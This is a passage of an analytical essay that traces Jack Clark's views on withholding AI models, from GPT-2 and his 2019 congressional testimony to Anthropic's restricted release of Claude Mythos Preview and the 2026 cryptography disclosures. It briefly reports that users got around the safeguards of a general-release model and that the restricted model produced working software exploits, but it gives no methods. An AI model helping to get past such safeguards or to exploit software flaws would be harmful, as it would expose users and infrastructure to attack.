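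Later, Representative Val Demings asked how intelligence agencies should forecast the effects of such technology. Clark said that its basic techniques were "published openly online", so the government could easily compile measures of how fast they were improving. He did not address the tension between this and his case for restraint. If more labs withheld their strongest models, as OpenAI had, government analysts would have less public material to measure. Labs could give them private access, as OpenAI had done for its partners, but Clark did not propose this to the committee.

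Members asked mostly about social media companies. Clark doubted that the government could control speech by treating platforms as publishers, because people quickly set up new platforms to evade the rules. He was more willing to hold users responsible for some of what they posted. When Representative Peter Welch asked who would be liable for a fake video that ruined a company's share offering, however, Clark deferred "to the lawyer". Drawing on his years as a journalist, he warned that corrections reach far fewer people than the original story, and that news organisations would need financial help to check facts.

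### The Science Committee and a footnote about independence

On 26 June Clark testified again, this time to the House Science Committee about the social and ethical implications of AI. Clark's written statement does not mention GPT-2 or publication norms, probably because it deals with accidents and biases rather than deliberate misuse. It is mainly about systems that are "good enough" to sell but fail some of the people who encounter them, such as commercial image software with higher error rates for women with darker skin.

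Measurement was again Clark's main proposal, and had been one of three themes in his April 2018 testimony. He called for the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service for AI, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop tests for bias. He also wanted federal agencies to disclose more about the AI they buy, and supported the proposed Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, partly because it would increase NIST's funding.

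The official record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains a firmer suggestion Clark made in passing. He said the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, could "gate for ethics on certain grant applications". This would let the foundation influence a project before it began and use its funding to enforce its conditions. Clark did not explain what the conditions should be or whether they should cover publication.

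Another witness, Meredith Whittaker of New York University's AI Now Institute, wanted technology companies to waive trade secrecy claims that obstruct oversight, arguing that secrecy made it nearly impossible for outsiders to test the companies' systems. When Representative Jerry McNerney asked how companies could do this without losing out to competitors, she said she wanted access only for independent auditors and researchers. Her proposal resembles OpenAI's partnerships in some ways, but she wanted the law to require this access, while OpenAI chose its own partners and could veto their papers.

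In the last footnote of his written statement, Clark explained why he could be blunt about the government's lack of technical expertise. OpenAI "does not deploy commercial products into the world", he wrote, so he had less reason to worry that regulators might respond by harming its business. He was right about the products, but OpenAI was no longer simply a non-profit. In March, OpenAI (2019) had announced a "capped-profit" company that now employed most of its staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and employees could share in the returns. The non-profit's board still controlled the company. The company said it was working only on new technology and hoped to decide how to make money after building safe artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

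That plan had changed by 22 July, 26 days after Clark's testimony, when OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become the preferred partner for commercialising whatever OpenAI developed short of artificial general intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, said the company could license some technologies to fund its research but was not obliged to.

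Clark may not have known about the deal when he wrote the footnote, but OpenAI already had investors who stood to gain if it made money, so it had some interest in how Congress might regulate it. The prospect of licensing also gave it a commercial reason to keep its models private. Clark and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that companies might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for this kind of secrecy.

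### What Congress did

Representative Jim Baird told the House Science Committee that members would spend the next few months working towards bipartisan legislation on a national AI strategy. Representative Daniel Lipinski had already introduced a bill on AI research. In December 2020 the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act became law. It directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated and synthetic media, and NIST to support work on measurements and standards for such media. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act followed in January 2021 and gave NIST broader duties on AI standards.

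These laws cover much of what Clark wanted on measurement and detection, but other witnesses and several members of Congress wanted similar things, so it is hard to say how much he influenced the laws. Neither law restricts what AI researchers may publish.

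## Clark's 2024 reassessment and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the next year, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In June 2024 he devoted much of an issue of Import AI to what he called "a cold eyed reckoning" with GPT-2. He was much more critical of OpenAI than he had been in 2019, but stopped short of writing that it should have released the full model immediately.

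Clark recalled that OpenAI's staff had just begun studying what they later called scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers make them larger. When they looked at GPT-2, they also had in mind the successors they could build by scaling it up, so their alarm was partly about models that did not exist yet. That was a reasonable motive for trying to establish a norm early, but it was poor evidence that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

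### What OpenAI got right and wrong

Clark wrote that all four misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that so far they seemed less significant than OpenAI had expected. He thought the internet "still has integrity" and that the most disruptive use of language models, producing low-grade text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. He gave no figures, so this is only an informed impression, but his admission is more credible because he had helped make the original predictions and had some reason to defend them.

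Clark also thought OpenAI had imagined the wrong culprits. Its staff had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but very few organisations had OpenAI's skills or money. Abuse became common once companies put simple interfaces on the technology, such as ChatGPT for text. Clark's examples for images were a website that showed visitors computer-generated faces and, later, Stable Diffusion.

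His other complaint was that OpenAI ran too few experiments. It had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online, but "there wasn't an experiment to back it up". Clark did think the research comparing synthetic news articles with real ones had grounded the discussion in some fact. OpenAI's partners at Cornell did that work after the company had decided to withhold the model. An impersonation test would not have been especially hard to design. Researchers could, for example, have asked volunteers to tell a colleague's real emails from generated ones.

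### A model that became 200 times cheaper

Clark's most concrete argument was that GPT-2 had become far cheaper to train. He took a public estimate that training it had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and doubled it to $100,000 to be conservative. He calculated that the same training would cost $250 in 2024, because computing had become cheaper and training methods more efficient, and doubled that to $500. The cost falls 200-fold using either the original or the doubled figures, and 100-fold using the lower 2019 figure and the higher 2024 one.

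The cost in 2024 may have been even lower. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated that training a "GPT-2 class" model cost around $20. That label could include the smallest version of GPT-2, which had less than a tenth of the largest version's parameters, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

If the cost fell at a steady rate, it halved about every eight months. Starting from Clark's $100,000, a copy would have cost roughly $35,000 after one year, $12,000 after two and $4,000 after three. Permanent withholding would have stopped fewer people every year, and by 2024 only those who could not afford $500. Honest researchers would have had to pay to repeat training that OpenAI had already done. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls this fast.

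But OpenAI withheld the full model for only nine months. At the same steady rate, the cost would have dropped from $100,000 to about $45,000 in that time, and most people who could not afford to train GPT-2 in February still could not afford it in November. The value of such a delay depends on what defenders accomplish before it ends, which Clark's numbers don't measure.

They also describe a model of fixed ability. In the previous issue of Import AI, Clark had written that training runs for the most advanced models easily cost more than $100 million. A lab that withholds such a model keeps it from ordinary criminals for much longer than OpenAI could have kept GPT-2 from them, though a similarly funded rival may catch up within months. Even if a model is cheap, a government can still punish people for what they do with it, as the deepfake bill Clark welcomed in 2019 would have done.

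### Did the delay provoke the replications?

Clark suspected that fewer groups would have rebuilt GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because they would have been less driven to "prove us wrong". He thought GROVER, OpenGPT-2 and Salesforce's CTRL were reactions to OpenAI's departure from the norm.

The motives that the replicators described to Shevlane support Clark only in part. The Brown students behind OpenGPT-2 and Connor Leahy, whom Clark left out, support his account because they were reacting to OpenAI's decision. GROVER's makers were studying fake-news detection and would have had a reason to build a specialised generator whatever OpenAI did. Salesforce's researchers objected to self-restraint, but they also wanted control over style that GPT-2 did not offer in the same way.

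Clark is almost certainly right about the number of replications, because few people bother to rebuild something they can download. But that number is a poor measure of whether the delay failed. Shevlane estimates that, even with the replications, the public waited several months longer than if OpenAI had published the weights in February 2019. The backlash did have other harmful effects, such as creating ill will towards OpenAI and giving other groups practice in training large models.

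### The policies Clark had come to distrust

By 2024 Clark was "increasingly at odds" with several proposals for regulating AI, including licences for developing AI systems, measures that would make large open-source models harder and more expensive to deploy, a temporary worldwide halt to development, and new agencies that would impose compliance barriers to deployment. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent chilling effect on reactor construction as a warning. He also disliked the use of "safety" as a catch-all justification for oversight when nobody had measured the risks or worked out who would cause them and how.

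Clark reasoned that people are bad at forecasting the timing and severity of AI risks, and that governments hold on to any power they receive. He called policy "a ratchet" and guaranteed that nobody would be able to take the power back. New powers are usually easier to grant than to withdraw, but his guarantee is too strong because governments sometimes deregulate. The United States, for example, abolished the board that set its air fares.

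In 2019, the same uncertainty had led Clark to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI should be cautious and wait. The two positions are compatible if the worry is about irreversible steps, since on Clark's account the public cannot get rid of a regulator, just as a lab cannot recall a published model. Clark did not make this connection himself, but he conceded that if AI kept improving as he expected, significant regulation might be necessary. He was unsure whether anyone had properly weighed the drawbacks.

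He remained confident about government monitoring of AI's capabilities and effects, joking that he hated to seem like "a single-issue voter". OpenAI had recommended such monitoring in its GPT-2 announcement, and he had requested it from Congress in 2019. He argued that it would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, and that much of the disagreement about policy came from different assumptions about the rate of progress. Monitoring also addresses the mistake he had just admitted, since better measurements should help people judge when a predicted danger is close. But it does not entirely avoid the ratchet problem, because if companies do not cooperate, somebody has to compel them to open their systems to inspection.

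### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Few developers copied staged release after 2019. According to The Decoder, the industry instead settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, either through a hosted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, or openly, as Meta did with LLaMA. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, said in 2019 that staged release was not particularly useful for something so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

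Anthropic returned to that precedent on 7 April 2026 with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how attackers could exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that only selected organisations would get access, so that they could fix important software before others had similar tools. Anthropic made this decision as a company, and the announcement does not mention Clark, who in March had become Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and leader of its new research unit, the Anthropic Institute.

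| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Four research institutions | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations, with about 150 more added later |
| Purpose of access | Studying misuse, bias and detection | Finding and fixing software flaws |
| Terms | Non-commercial agreement | Up to $100 million in free usage, then paid |
| General release | The full model, after nine months | A related model with safeguards, after nine weeks |
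| Who has the weights afterwards | Anyone who downloads them | Anthropic |

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had offered. It reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had already fixed the examples Anthropic described.

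For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic publishes it, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same document in April. This partly solves a problem that OpenAI's critics raised in 2019, when they had to take many of its claims on trust. Outsiders still can't judge how serious the flaws are until Anthropic reveals them.

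In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted the "general precautionary principle" behind the GPT-2 delay with the specific danger from Mythos. He accepted Anthropic's account largely because the company had publicly demonstrated many flaws and because false claims would have backfired once its partners used the model. He was less happy with how Anthropic had decided to withhold the model, since its safety policy did not treat cyberattacks as a major category of risk and so did not require it to do so. The decision may reflect well on Anthropic's judgement, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the company's written rules.

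The model's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, varied a lot with the task. The Decoder reported Anthropic's results from a test on Firefox flaws, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced only two in several hundred attempts. The gap was much narrower on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in open-source software, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The security company AISLE found that small models could detect the same flaws as Mythos Preview. This suggests that attackers could find some of these flaws without Mythos, in which case withholding it protected the public less than Anthropic implied, and fixing the flaws was even more urgent. AISLE's result does not make the models equivalent, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than locating it among millions of lines, and exploiting it takes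 further skill.

The delay also had a more practical purpose than OpenAI's. A software company that repairs a flaw stays protected after other developers build equally capable models, so even a short head start can have lasting value. This is the best answer to Clark's argument about falling costs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reported that the model had identified more than 10,000 flaws in important software by 22 May. The number repaired would be a better measure of success, since finding a flaw does not make software safer until the flaw is fixed.

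Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but wanted to offer models of similar ability once it had better safeguards. It launched one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, went to organisations that already had access to the Preview. Anthropic said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Like OpenAI in 2019, it had not said in its April announcement how robust they would need to be, so it was judging its own progress against an unpublished standard.

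Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* called the cautious roll-out justified, but observed that users can get around safeguards and apparently did so shortly after Fable's release. Days later, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to block foreign access to its two leading models, according to Odd Lots' *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable, that a set of US organisations regained access with the government's approval, and that the government later lifted its export controls. Anthropic could obey the order because it had kept the weights, whereas OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 after releasing the full model in November 2019.

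Outside defenders had to rely on Anthropic's choice of partners, much as academics had relied on OpenAI's. The launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. Jeremy Howard's earlier worry that small organisations would lack the tools to defend themselves still applied, although Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups and let open-source maintainers apply for access. In October it opened a broader programme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals.

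Anthropic also had a more obvious commercial interest than OpenAI had in 2019. The April announcement included prices for the period after the free credits ran out. By mid-June the company was valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October. Restricting a model costs a company sales, but it also advertises the model's capabilities to the large businesses most likely to pay for it. The developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was warranted. The repaired flaws are better evidence of whether the caution was warranted than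 guesses about Anthropic's motives.

### What Clark said about release and disclosure in 2026

In *Import AI 452*, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, Clark (2026) reported Lyptus Research's finding that AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. He warned that an AI good at finding flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes", and called AI an "everything machine". This was his omni-use argument from 2018 with stronger evidence. It explains why a developer might choose its users carefully, but Clark did not argue in that issue for withholding any particular model.

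On 13 April he discussed Mythos on stage at the Semafor World Economy summit in Washington. "This is not a special model," he said, as quoted in Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to release open-weight models with the same capabilities a year to a year and a half after that. On this forecast, anyone could download such a model by some point between mid-2027 and early 2028. Defenders would therefore have only a temporary advantage, which is consistent with what Clark wrote about cost in 2024. He had also said then that people in AI are bad at making this kind of prediction about timing.

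YesPress' *jack clark* quotes him that month as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", which he introduced as "our position", meaning Anthropic's. When labs keep their best models private, government analysts lose public material, and direct briefings could make up for some of it. Clark had not addressed this problem in his 2019 testimony to Congress.

Clark was more specific in an interview recorded on 17 June for Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast. Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, asked whether the public should trust a rather eccentric group of San Francisco researchers to decide what everyone else learned about AI. In the edited transcript from The Transcript Desk, Clark calls these researchers brilliant explorers but says "you don't want only that class of people calling the shots". He wanted policymakers, economists and the public to be able to argue for what a lab should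 reveal. He said that eventually "disclosure should be required by law".

Clark was talking about reports on the tests companies run and their results, which are separate from the release of a model. A law could require Anthropic to publish what Mythos can do while letting the company choose who uses the model. Clark also said Anthropic had recently proposed third-party testing for national-security risks. He suggested that companies might have to verify the identity of customers who want the most powerful biological models, as banks do with their customers. He expected some such system to emerge but did not say who should make the final decision on a release.

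These ideas go further than the voluntary norms Clark promoted in 2019 and are slightly at odds with his 2024 warnings about regulators. He also told Odd Lots that the world needs the option to slow AI development, or in extreme circumstances to pause it, if tests show that systems are becoming much less controllable. In 2024, he had listed a worldwide halt among the ideas he distrusted. An option that depends on evidence is different from a halt justified by a forecast, and he said the evidence did not yet warrant a halt. But someone would need the authority to enforce a pause, and he had said governments never return that sort of power.

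In October Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that AI systems' improved coding had made them better at both defending and attacking computers. Clark (2026) introduced the speech in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*. He had called himself only a translator on the GPT-2 podcast, but in the newsletter he described himself as a translator between communities, a narrator of AI progress and one of the people behind it, and wrote that he wanted to be clear about "my own culpability".

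### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Although Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, in July 2026 it published two of the model's results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, along with a post describing the research. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, explains that one was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Researchers often study reduced versions to learn how much protection the full cipher provides, and an attack on one does not by itself expose anyone's data.

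On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI took the opposite approach with a more serious discovery. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

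The statement does not mention Clark, so it is evidence of how the two companies behave, not of what he thinks. It resembles the delayed disclosure that he and his co-authors considered borrowing from computer security in 2018. But the companies cannot wait for a single developer to issue a repair, because the weakness is in the mathematics and everyone who relies on it has to move to a different system. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own moves to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will probably take longer.

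By announcing the weaknesses, the companies also revealed to anyone looking for them that they exist and that AI models can find them. OpenAI's publicity about GPT-2 had similarly encouraged other groups to rebuild it. Here, though, the companies had little choice, because they could hardly persuade the rest of the internet to replace its cryptography without giving a reason.
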